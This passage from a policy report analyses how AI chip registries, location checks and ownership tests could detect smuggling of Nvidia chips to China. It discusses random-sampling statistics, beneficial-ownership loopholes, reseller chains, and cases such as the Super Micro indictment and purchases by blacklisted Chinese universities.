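CNAS assumes that bringing a chip back from China before the deadline would be either easy to detect or too difficult. This seems optimistic for a single chip, even with Avellar and Grunewald's limit of 24 to 48 hours, because a courier could fly from Shenzhen with the chip in hand luggage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established shipping company, but that would prove only where the final parcel was posted. However, a smuggler would have to repeat the trip for every missing chip that BIS happened to choose, and each trip would risk a customs search.

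### How many chips to check

Random checks can detect large-scale smuggling without anyone inspecting every chip. Suppose a share *f* of the registered chips is missing. A random check then has a chance of 1 − *f* of choosing a chip that is present. The chance that *n* checks all choose chips that are present is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. In every other case, at least one check finds a missing chip:

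chance of catching at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 2% of the Johor chips, or 80, were missing. With 150 checks, the chance of choosing only chips that are present is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of catching at least one missing chip is about 95%. The true chance of catching one is slightly higher, because an inspector would not choose the same chip twice.

The formula can be turned around to give the number of checks needed for a chosen level of confidence, *p*:

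n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

CNAS used this version to calculate how many checks BIS would need to detect the loss of 10,000 chips, or 1% of a world total of one million. For 90% confidence, BIS would need 229 checks. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year.

The number of checks depends on the share of chips that is missing, which makes large thefts easy to detect and small ones very hard:

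| Missing chips | Chips in the registry | Share missing | Checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4,000 | 2% | 149 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 1% | 299 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 80 | 1 million | 0.008% | about 37,400 |

The first and last rows show the same theft. An inspector who concentrates on Johor would probably find it with 149 checks, but BIS would need about 37,400 if it sampled chips worldwide. CNAS therefore suggests checking risky buyers more often than trusted cloud companies. It would also exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips as long as these remain a small part of the market, though a smuggler could exploit this exemption by splitting an order among shell companies.

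The work is modest. CNAS expects each returned chip to take staff less than 10 minutes, so 150 would take about 25 hours. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or 150 in about eight weeks, but those inspections also include reading records of what each chip has computed. CNAS estimates that a full programme would cost about $11 million a year, mostly for permanent staff. Increasing inspections from 500 to 5,000 a year would add only $0.9 million. A pilot using BIS's existing inspectors could cost less than $1 million.

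The formula assumes that every chip present passes the check, but an honest owner can fail because a courier is late or a clerk mistypes a serial number. If 1% of checks on chips that are present failed for such reasons, 150 checks would produce at least one failure 78% of the time with no chips missing, and 99% of the time with 2% missing. A single failure would therefore be weak evidence of smuggling. The number of failures is more informative, since it would average 1.5 with no chips missing and about 4.5 with 2% missing.

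### Chips that pass every check

These checks can catch a company that kept its name in the registry after selling its chips, because it cannot produce them, but not a company that has the chips and holds them for somebody else.

In the Johor example, BIS could ask for all 4,000 chips. The Singapore company would get them from the cloud firm and deliver them on time, and every serial number would match. No chips would be missing, so *f* would be zero, and the formula would give a zero chance of catching anything however many checks BIS made. The result would be the same whether the tenant's parent was Japanese or Chinese, and even if the Singapore company were only a nominal owner that had bought the chips with another firm's money and followed that firm's orders.

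An inspector who visits the site might learn more by asking who rents the machines, but couldn't check the answer against the registry because none of the designs includes a field for the tenant. The 2025 CNAS draft comes closest, since it would record who owns or operates the site, but it does not treat a lease as a change of ownership.

### Chips outside the registry

A random draw can select only registered chips, and many chips were sold before any registry existed. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* put the number of existing AI chips in the millions and identified no central effort to track them. Under the 2025 CNAS draft, a registry would record transfers made after a starting date, so a chip that stayed with the same owner in the same building might never be entered. Chips already smuggled into China would not be entered either, since nobody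 there would have a reason to report them.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could find older chips by ordering owners to report them, searching distributors' sales records and interviewing the technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The Johor cluster, with 4,000 chips, falls in the uncertain part of this range, although its sales records would help governments find it.

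Unregistered old chips become less of a problem over time, because faster chips make them less useful. Shavit expects this to happen gradually but warns that unregistered chips limit how small a secret training run inspectors could detect.

Checking only declared items has failed before. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting known nuclear facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald cite as one reason it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began considering a wider range of information about each country. A chip regulator could also use power consumption data and informants to look for unregistered data centres.

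Chips made outside US control are harder to include in a US registry. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided about 10% of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. The other sources it considered were Nvidia's H20 chips, which China could then import legally, and Huawei's Ascend chips, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and by TSMC. The registry could list the H20s, but BIS could hardly make Huawei report who bought its chips.

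An international registry could include Huawei's chips if China joined. Belfield thinks an agreement among US allies without China is more likely. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with China as a founding member. It defines clusters by computing power, regardless of who made the chips, and their examples include Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. Each member, including China, would compile its own part of the registry, so a government that wanted a secret AI project could leave chips out. Scher and colleagues consider this a significant challenge and would rely on intelligence agencies and inspections requested by other members to find the missing chips.

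## Would a registry entry name the party in control?

Even in a complete and error-free registry of the world's AI chips, most entries would name only a legal owner, such as the Singapore company in the Johor example. Banks, tax offices and sanctions agencies have struggled for decades with companies that act for somebody else. Governments have written several tests to identify who that is, but the tests can give different answers for the same company.

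Under anti-money-laundering rules, a company's beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls it. A chip's beneficial controller can also be an individual, but export officials more often want the name of a firm or a government. Suppose the Malaysian tenant's foreign parent has thousands of shareholders, and no individual owns a quarter of it. A register of beneficial owners might then list the parent's senior managers or nobody. The parent's own name would be more useful to the officials.

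### Shares, control and headquarters

In many countries, anyone who holds at least a set percentage of a company's shares or votes, often 25%, counts as an owner, and the company must report them. This is fairly easy to check if the share records are accurate.

Most registers add a second test for people who control a company by other means, such as a right to appoint most of its directors. The international accounting standard IFRS 10 sets out a detailed version of this test. An investor controls a company if it has power over the company's main activities, shares in the company's gains and losses, and can use its power to affect them. In one of the standard's examples, an investor with 48% of the votes has control because thousands of other shareholders hold the rest and none has more than 1%.

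The US chip rules instead depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this test is still in force. Some exporters had been unsure because a January 2025 rule moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. The guidance does not give a percentage for deciding which company counts as a parent. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to analyse their customers' ultimate beneficial ownership, so in practice exporters need much the same information as a bank.

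A headquarters test is harder to avoid than one based on where a company is registered. Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but its headquarters are in Hangzhou, so the US rules treat it as Chinese. But companies can move their headquarters, as the clothing retailer Shein did from China to Singapore. A Chinese investor might also direct a Singapore company without being its parent.

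The November 2026 rule on remote access partly addresses this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects data centres and exporters to look for any direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries, but the licence requirement still depends on where a company has its headquarters. In January 2026, BIS wrote a broader test for the laboratories that inspect chips before export to China. Such a laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not otherwise be controlled by a company from a restricted country, and must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. An investor who has control without a majority of the shares could therefore disqualify a laboratory, but would not necessarily make a chip buyer count as Chinese.

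### The 50% affiliates rule

BIS also restricts individual companies by name through its Entity List, which contains foreign firms and organisations that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to deal with them. For years, a listing covered a firm's branches in the same country but not a legally separate subsidiary, unless BIS listed the subsidiary too, so a listed firm could set up a new company and order through it.

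BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed firms own at least 50% of, directly or indirectly. Their stakes are added together, so two listed firms with 25% each are enough. Exporters must find out who owns their customers, and BIS can penalise them even for unknowing mistakes. An exporter that cannot determine the percentage must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping.

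BIS chose 50% partly because the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US financial sanctions, already used that figure and many companies knew how to apply it. A large minority stake or a shared director is only a "red flag" under the BIS rule, meaning the exporter has to investigate further. BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) explain in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the suspension was part of a US–China trade deal and that the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted. In the week the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*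 (2026) prolonged it through 10 January 2027.

In December 2026, therefore, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed firm is not automatically subject to the firm's restrictions. The suspension does not affect the headquarters test, which still covers Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad. The suspension matters more for listed firms from countries that are not under a US arms embargo. If BIS listed the Singapore company, for example, the listing would not automatically apply to the company's new subsidiary in Japan.

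### A 25% interest inside the rule and a 49% interest outside it

Suppose the affiliates rule were in force, and a listed firm, X, owned 50% of a holding company that owned 50% of the Singapore company. X's economic interest is the product of the two stakes:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25%

If the Singapore company paid out $100 million in profits, X would be entitled to $25 million. The affiliates rule looks at each link separately instead of multiplying the stakes. It restricts the holding company because X owns half of it, then restricts the Singapore company because the restricted holding company owns half of that. Another 50% link would reduce X's interest to 12.5% without changing the result. Yet X does not have a majority at either level, and the other shareholders might be able to block everything it wants to do with the chips.

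Now suppose a different listed firm, Y, owns 49% of the Singapore company directly, and 51 passive investors own 1% each. Y picks the chief executive, lends the money for the chips and approves the tenants. It would get $49 million of the same payout, almost twice what X would receive. The affiliates rule would not restrict the Singapore company, although Y's stake would be a red flag.

OFAC's version has the same gap. *OFAC 31 CFR 546.412*, an annotated copy of a sanctions regulation, quotes OFAC's advice that its rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control". Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* likewise says OFAC has historically applied the rule strictly to nominal ownership. As a partial safeguard, OFAC generally forbids Americans to deal with a sanctioned individual acting for an unsanctioned company. They could not enter a contract signed by a sanctioned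 chief executive, but the company could perhaps find somebody else to sign.

A stake below 50% can also drop out of the calculation. In an example from ACSS, an association of sanctions specialists, a sanctioned person holds 50% of one company and through it 25% of a target company. The person also owns less than 50% of a second company that owns part of the target, so none of the second company's holding counts and the target stays unsanctioned. By the same reasoning, someone who owned 49% of a company that owned all of the target would be counted as owning none of it.

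Company registers would treat X and Y differently again. The EU has adopted a rule, due to apply from July 2027, that multiplies the stakes along a chain of ownership and counts anyone who reaches 25%. The UK register requires more than 25%, and counts a stake held through another company only if the person has a majority stake in that company. The last three rows of the table treat X and Y as individuals because these tests are meant to identify human owners.

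| Test | X: 50% of a company that owns 50% | Y: 49% and effective command |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the Singapore company | Singapore | Singapore |
| BIS affiliates rule | Restricted | Not restricted, but a red flag |
| EU share threshold from 2027 | Counts, at exactly 25% | Counts |
| UK share threshold | Does not count | Counts |
| Control by other means | Depends on X's powers | Counts |

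The control test fits the Johor problem best, but it depends on evidence that an exporter may never see, such as the loan agreement or Y's instructions to the chief executive. A percentage test is easier to enforce but also easier to avoid, since X could take the Singapore company outside the rule by selling one percentage point of the holding company.

### Trusts, leases and loans

Ownership percentages describe a company, but the name in a chip's entry may belong to somebody with even less say. The most direct method of hiding a controller is to use a nominee, who holds the chips or the company's shares on another person's instructions. The agreement between them is usually private. Other arrangements have more ordinary purposes:

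| Arrangement | Name in the owner field | Who may still decide what the chips compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nominee | The nominee | The person giving the instructions |
| Trust | The trustee | Whoever can direct the trustee or use the chips under a separate agreement |
| Sale and leaseback | The finance company that bought the chips | The former owner, which now rents them |
| Special-purpose company | A company set up to hold these chips | The firm that set it up, or its main tenant |
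| Loan secured on the chips | Usually the borrower | The borrower or its tenants, unless the lender repossesses the chips |

AI companies use these arrangements at a very large scale. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, announced a $2.3 billion loan secured on its Nvidia chips in 2023 and has borrowed through subsidiaries set up for the purpose. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that Elon Musk's company xAI was arranging about $20 billion through a special-purpose company that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. A registry would presumably name the special-purpose company. In the same month, Meta sold 80% of the venture building its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl, and agreed to rent the site back. The deal concerned buildings rather than chips, but it left Meta, the site's user, with only a 20% stake, below both the 25% and 50% thresholds.

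None of these firms was hiding. Lenders like to keep valuable equipment separate from a borrower's other debts, and special-purpose companies do this well. An unfamiliar name in a registry is therefore weak evidence of concealment. Suppose 80% of clusters with a hidden controller were held by special-purpose companies, compared with 60% of honest ones (these figures are also invented). The likelihood ratio would be 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3. An investigator who started with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) that somebody was hiding would move only to 1 to 3 (25%).

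Reports of ownership changes can mislead about who controls the chips. If the Singapore company sold the chips to a leasing firm and rented them back, the registry would receive 4,000 changes of owner, although the same tenant was still running the same programs. If Y instead bought all the shares in the Singapore company, control could change without altering any entry, because the Singapore company would still own the chips. A registry would show that change only if it also required reports of changes in the owner's shareholders, which the designs in the previous section do not list as a field.

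### Aircraft in American trusts

Aircraft registries have dealt with the same problem for much longer. With some exceptions, US law allows only American citizens, permanent residents and certain US-based companies to register a plane in the United States. A foreigner can still get a plane registered there by transferring it to an American trustee, often a bank. The trustee becomes the legal owner and is named in the registry, while a separate agreement lets the foreigner fly the plane.

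The rules include a control test that bars foreigners from having more than 25% of the power to direct or remove the trustee. The test only covers power over the trustee, but a security official who sees an unexpected plane would usually rather know who is flying it.

In *FAA's Civil Aviation Registry Lacks Information Needed for Aviation Safety and Security Measures* (2013), the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the registry lacked important information for about 5,600 aircraft, or 54% of those in trusts for foreigners. Seven years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Federal Aviation Administration still relied largely on applicants' own statements that they were eligible and did not verify key details. Aircraft are large, have numbers painted on their sides and need permission to fly in most places,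 so they should be easier to track than chips. A chip registry that depended on similar statements would probably do no better at identifying who was in control.

### Ships under foreign flags

Shipping is an example of how a register can be accurate and public without revealing much about control. Every ship on international voyages sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and many countries accept owners from anywhere. According to UN Trade and Development's shipping reviews, roughly 70% of the world fleet's capacity is registered outside the owner's country. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have the largest registers, and most of the ships on them have foreign owners.

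The *Ever Given*, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, flew the Panamanian flag. A Japanese company owned it, a German company managed its crew, and Evergreen of Taiwan had chartered it. Someone who knew only the owner's name could not have worked out which company decided where the ship went.

The International Maritime Organization's numbering scheme gives each large ship a number that stays with the hull through every change of name, flag or owner. Investigators can use this number to piece together a ship's history from several countries' records. A chip registry could use serial numbers in the same way, but they would connect only the owners who appeared in the registry's records.

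### Registers of company owners

Officials who found the Singapore company in a chip registry could look up its owners in a separate company ownership register. The quality of that information would depend on the country.

Since 2016, the United Kingdom has required most companies to name the people with significant control over them, in a register that anyone can search for free. Global Witness, a campaign group, reported in *The Companies We Keep* (2018) that more than 4,000 of the listed controllers were under two years old, and that five people were listed as controlling over 6,000 companies between them. Many of the birth dates were probably typing errors, and 4,000 is a small fraction of a register with about four million companies. An implausible birth date is easy to spot, but this kind of analysis would not reveal a plausible adult who takes orders from someone else.

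In November 2025, the UK began requiring controllers to verify their identity. This should remove invented people, though a nominee with a genuine passport would still pass.

A related UK register covers foreign companies that own UK property. Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023), in *Catch Me If You Can*, found that essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public for 71% of the properties these companies held. Most of the gaps came from the scheme's design, and the companies had not necessarily broken its rules. Many had named a trustee, for instance. If a chip registry's form allowed similar gaps, stricter enforcement would not fill them.

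Firms that set up companies for others are another weak point. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Some of these firms may have become more careful since, but a buyer needs to find only one that still doesn't ask for proper identification.

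### Narrower reporting in the United States and Europe

The United States briefly had a much broader system. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, most small companies had to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to file. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners.

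The change matters because smugglers can buy chips in the United States and then export them. If a new Delaware company ordered 500 chips, investigators could no longer expect to find its owners in FinCEN's database.

They might still learn the owners' names from the company's bank. A separate rule requires US banks to identify and verify the beneficial owners of their business customers. FinCEN proposed changes to this rule on 17 November 2026, which WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes as limited. One change would make permanent an exemption that spares banks from collecting the same information each time a customer opens another account. WilmerHale welcomes this because the repeated questions annoy customers and add little. But the bank's records could be wrong if the company has since changed hands.

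In Europe, the public has lost much of its access to ownership data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that opening beneficial-ownership registers to everyone interfered too much with privacy, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands were among the countries that quickly closed theirs. A 2024 directive guarantees access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering, and gave member states until July 2026 to enact those provisions. National authorities and financial-intelligence units keep fuller access. An American exporter that only wants to screen a customer may find it harder to show a legitimate interest.

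Singapore, home of the legal owner in the Johor example, has had a central register of company controllers since 2020. Its authorities can search the register, but the public cannot. BIS would therefore need Singapore's help to compare the chip registry with the company register, and would still rely largely on what the company had reported.

Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic about finding hidden owners before a sale. They recommend that exporters use commercial platforms to search corporate filings for links between a customer and a restricted firm. This can reveal a common director or a chain of subsidiaries that a name search would miss. BIS also tells companies to check when a new chip customer was set up, particularly whether it was after October 2022, when the chip controls began. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that such screening does not work as continuous monitoring. It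 also depends on filings that name the right people, so closing registers weakens it.

### Who answers for a false entry?

A supporter of registries could reply that even a wrong entry is useful, because someone has to sign it. If the Singapore company claimed to own chips that really belonged to Y, the company and the signer would have made a false statement to BIS, which prosecutors might find easier to prove than a conspiracy across several countries. Investigators would also have an address, a bank account and a person to question.

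Experience with aircraft partly supports this. In 2014, The New York Times reported on an American-registered jet at an airport in Tehran. The registry listed the Bank of Utah, a trustee for more than a thousand aircraft, which could not explain why this one was in Iran. Even so, the bank was a known company with an office in the United States, and a Ghanaian firm soon emerged as the plane's user. Since 2013, the aviation agency has expected trustees to identify an aircraft's operator within two business days of a request. A chip registry could impose the same duty on trustees and finance companies, which would make entries that name them much more useful.

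The *Ever Given* is a similar case. Egypt could claim compensation without working out who ultimately controlled the ship. It held the vessel for about three months, until the owner and its insurers agreed to a settlement.

A chip's owner can be harder to hold to account. US law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction for breaking export rules, and prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations. At $36,000 a chip, the low end of the earlier smuggling estimate, the Johor cluster would be worth $144 million and the maximum civil penalty would be $288 million. That penalty would deter a bank much more than a shell company whose only assets were the chips, especially if the chips were already gone. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign firms by itself, but a criminal case requires an indictment and extradition.

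Larger penalties would not help identify the controller if the form requires only the legal owner's name. The Singapore company in the original example does own the chips, so its answer would be true, nobody would be liable for it, and investigators would have no discrepancy to pursue. Penalties would help only if the owner also had to state who directs the use of the chips and correct that answer when it changed.

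## How do resellers separate the recorded buyer from the real one?

The Singapore company in the Johor example could have bought its 4,000 chips directly from Nvidia, but many buyers get theirs through two or three other firms. Each seller learns the name of its own customer but often must rely on that customer's word about what happens to the chips next. A smuggler therefore needs only one company willing to order the chips in its own name and pass them to somebody else.

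### From Nvidia to the end customer

Avellar and Grunewald describe several sales routes. Some end customers buy from Nvidia, and others buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. Large distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, rarely sell to end customers and mostly supply resellers. A long chain might look like this:

| Seller | Usual customers | What the seller normally knows | What it often takes on trust |
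|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Server builders, distributors, some large users | Who ordered the chips | Where those companies' customers will put them |
| Server builder | Distributors, resellers, end customers | Each server's serial number and delivery address | Whether the buyer will keep the servers |
| Distributor | Resellers | The reseller's name and order history | Who the reseller's customer is |
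| Reseller | End customers, other resellers | Who pays and where the servers go | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |

Honest resellers also have a reason to keep quiet about their customers, since a supplier that knew the names could sell to them directly.

### What a seller has to know

An exporter that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks US rules even if it does so by mistake. But Nvidia or a server builder is liable for a reseller's diversion of a chip only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller intended it.

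Under US export regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts. Red flags oblige a seller to investigate. Avellar and Grunewald's examples include an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs and a configuration that wouldn't work at the declared site. A seller also may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

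Suppose a distributor sells 500 servers to a Malaysian reseller with a plausible customer and a suitable building. The distributor sees no red flags. If the reseller then sells the servers to a second reseller, which sends them to Shenzhen, the distributor may never learn of the resale or the shipment.

US rules still bind the resellers because, as US agencies put it, "the law follows the goods". But the company best placed to know the real buyer is often the hardest for BIS to reach, since BIS would need foreign company records to trace the sales, and perhaps a foreign government's help to get them.

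Location checks could strengthen the original seller's duty to investigate. If Nvidia's software showed that 500 chips had stopped responding a week after a resale, Nvidia would have a red flag it could not have seen in 2023. It might then have to investigate before selling more chips to the same customer.

### How many chips have smugglers diverted?

Published figures range from dozens of chips to hundreds of thousands, mainly because some are counts of documented cases and others are estimates of the whole trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, corporate data and South-east Asian trade data, and counted only chips named in them.

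| Figure | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 chips, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 2024 | CNAS estimate |
| More than 450,000 chips | 2024 and 2025 | Estimate cited by Tavenner |
| At least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million | July 2025 to January 2026 | C4ADS count of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions |
| 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million | 2023 to 2025 | C4ADS count of shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China |
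| At least $510 million of servers | Late April to mid-May 2025 | US prosecutors' allegation in the Super Micro case |

C4ADS believes its counts almost certainly understate the trade. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that restricted Nvidia chips are often hidden in large orders covering many products, which makes them hard to find in the records.

The Super Micro allegation makes a total in the hundreds of thousands easier to believe, although it does not confirm any particular figure. At the $36,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by the 2024 estimate, $510 million would buy roughly 10,000 to 14,000 chips. One group would then have moved as many chips in about three weeks as the low end of the CNAS range for all of 2024.

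Smuggled shipments can also be small. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found were worth an average of $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip server. The 2023 CNAS registry would have exempted purchases of eight or fewer chips, so it could have missed many shipments of this size.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men connected with Super Micro, a California server builder. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the claims against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

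The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged route:

1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a South-east Asian firm, known in the indictment as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1.
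3. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went to customers in China, whom outside brokers had found.

Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of them went to China in a few weeks of 2025, but they have not published a total for shipments to China over the two years.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, held back shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

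The group allegedly put thousands of replica servers in places where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors say that before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

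Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, with sentencing set for September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

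Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which describes itself as a victim of the deception. Fortune (2026) reported that its independent directors hired a law firm and forensic accountants to investigate. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports to China. They included two local Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). If the accusations are true, some employees of the selling companies knew much more than the paperwork showed.

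### Would a check have caught it sooner?

A landmark in Singapore would probably have had no responses to time, because the servers seem to have left for China without ever running in South-east Asia. Company-1 also claimed to be keeping them in storage, which would have explained the lack of responses.

A deadline for the first reply would have made that excuse harder to keep up. If BIS had required every chip to reply to a landmark server within 30 days of delivery, chips delivered between late April and mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-June, about two months before the company's August audit and six months before the Commerce inspection. The missing replies would have given investigators a reason to ask to see some of the chips, though they would not have shown that the chips were in China.

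A registry would have listed Company-1 as the owner, as the conspirators wanted everyone to believe. It would still have been useful for choosing chips at random and demanding their return. If a fifth of Company-1's chips were missing (roughly $510 million out of $2.5 billion), 14 requests would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. BIS could also have made those requests in June 2025 if Company-1 had already registered its purchases.

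Inspectors did visit, but a replica with a convincing sticker can pass a visual check. An inspector can expose a replica by picking a server, having it switched on and sending its GPU a random number to sign. This test needs no landmark or precise timing, and it would have worked at the August audit as well as in December.

None of these checks would have identified the customers in China. The evidence about them seems to have come from private messages. Prosecutors say the defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

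Congress is considering paying insiders for such information. The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The bill would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their tips and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. A $100 million fine would therefore earn the informant at least $10 million, which is a strong incentive for an employee of an American server builder. However, a tip about an empty shell company might never lead to a fine that BIS could collect.

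### Other prosecutions

In another case from March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes three people who allegedly sought chips from a Californian hardware company to send to China through Thailand. NTD reports that one of them ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, on behalf of a Thai firm in 2023, and that about 600 of the servers contained a controlled chip. A location check doesn't help at this stage because the seller still has the chips. The seller's best chance of identifying the real buyer is to investigate the Thai firm and ask where it would install 750 servers.

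Some smugglers buy chips inside the United States. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four US residents over exports of Nvidia GPUs to China. Prosecutors said the group used a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had never sold any property. A registry that covered domestic sales would have listed a real estate company as the chips' owner, and a simple check of its line of business might have raised questions.

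The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would do little about purchases like these. Its requirements start when chips are exported, and a smuggler who buys chips in the United States will not tell the Commerce Department that he is exporting them.

Prosecutors are still bringing cases. Constantin reports that in early October 2026 they charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

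### Chips at blacklisted universities

Unlike the Super Micro paperwork, Chinese procurement records openly name the final buyer but show little about how the chips reached China.

*Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, November 2026) describes a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s for its management school. The university has been on the US Entity List since 2001, and BIS normally refuses licences to supply it. It bought the chips from a local company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, which Reuters could not find a way to contact.

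The two chips cost 874,700 yuan in total, or about $61,500 each. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) notes that the result notice doesn't confirm that the chips were delivered or where they came from. But Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fill an order before announcing the winner, which makes it more likely that the seller had the chips or could get them.

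Other institutions made similar purchases. Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September, and Wuhan University of Technology bought four A100s and a server with an H100. *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026) adds that Beihang University, which has close ties to China's defence industry, bought four A800s in April. CNN found at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

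Some of the chips might have entered China legally. Nvidia designed the A800 for China and could sell it there until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, so Beihang's might be old stock. The H200s could have come in under the January 2026 policy that allows some exports to China. Reselling them to Northwestern Polytechnical would still have broken US rules, because that policy does not cover firms and universities on the Entity List.

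Whether a location check would have helped depends on which route the chips took:

- If a smuggler diverted the H200s from Malaysia after they had been running there, a landmark could have detected their absence at the next check, possibly months before the sale in October.
- If the H200s entered China with a licence, their location would have been acceptable. A landmark would have detected nothing wrong when a local dealer sold them to the university, even if it could tell that they had moved to Xi'an.

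A registry might have listed the last owner to file a report, but the dealer would have had little reason to add the university's name. Return requests could have revealed that the registered owner no longer had the chips. A campus inspection would have been the most direct check, but BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect anything in China.

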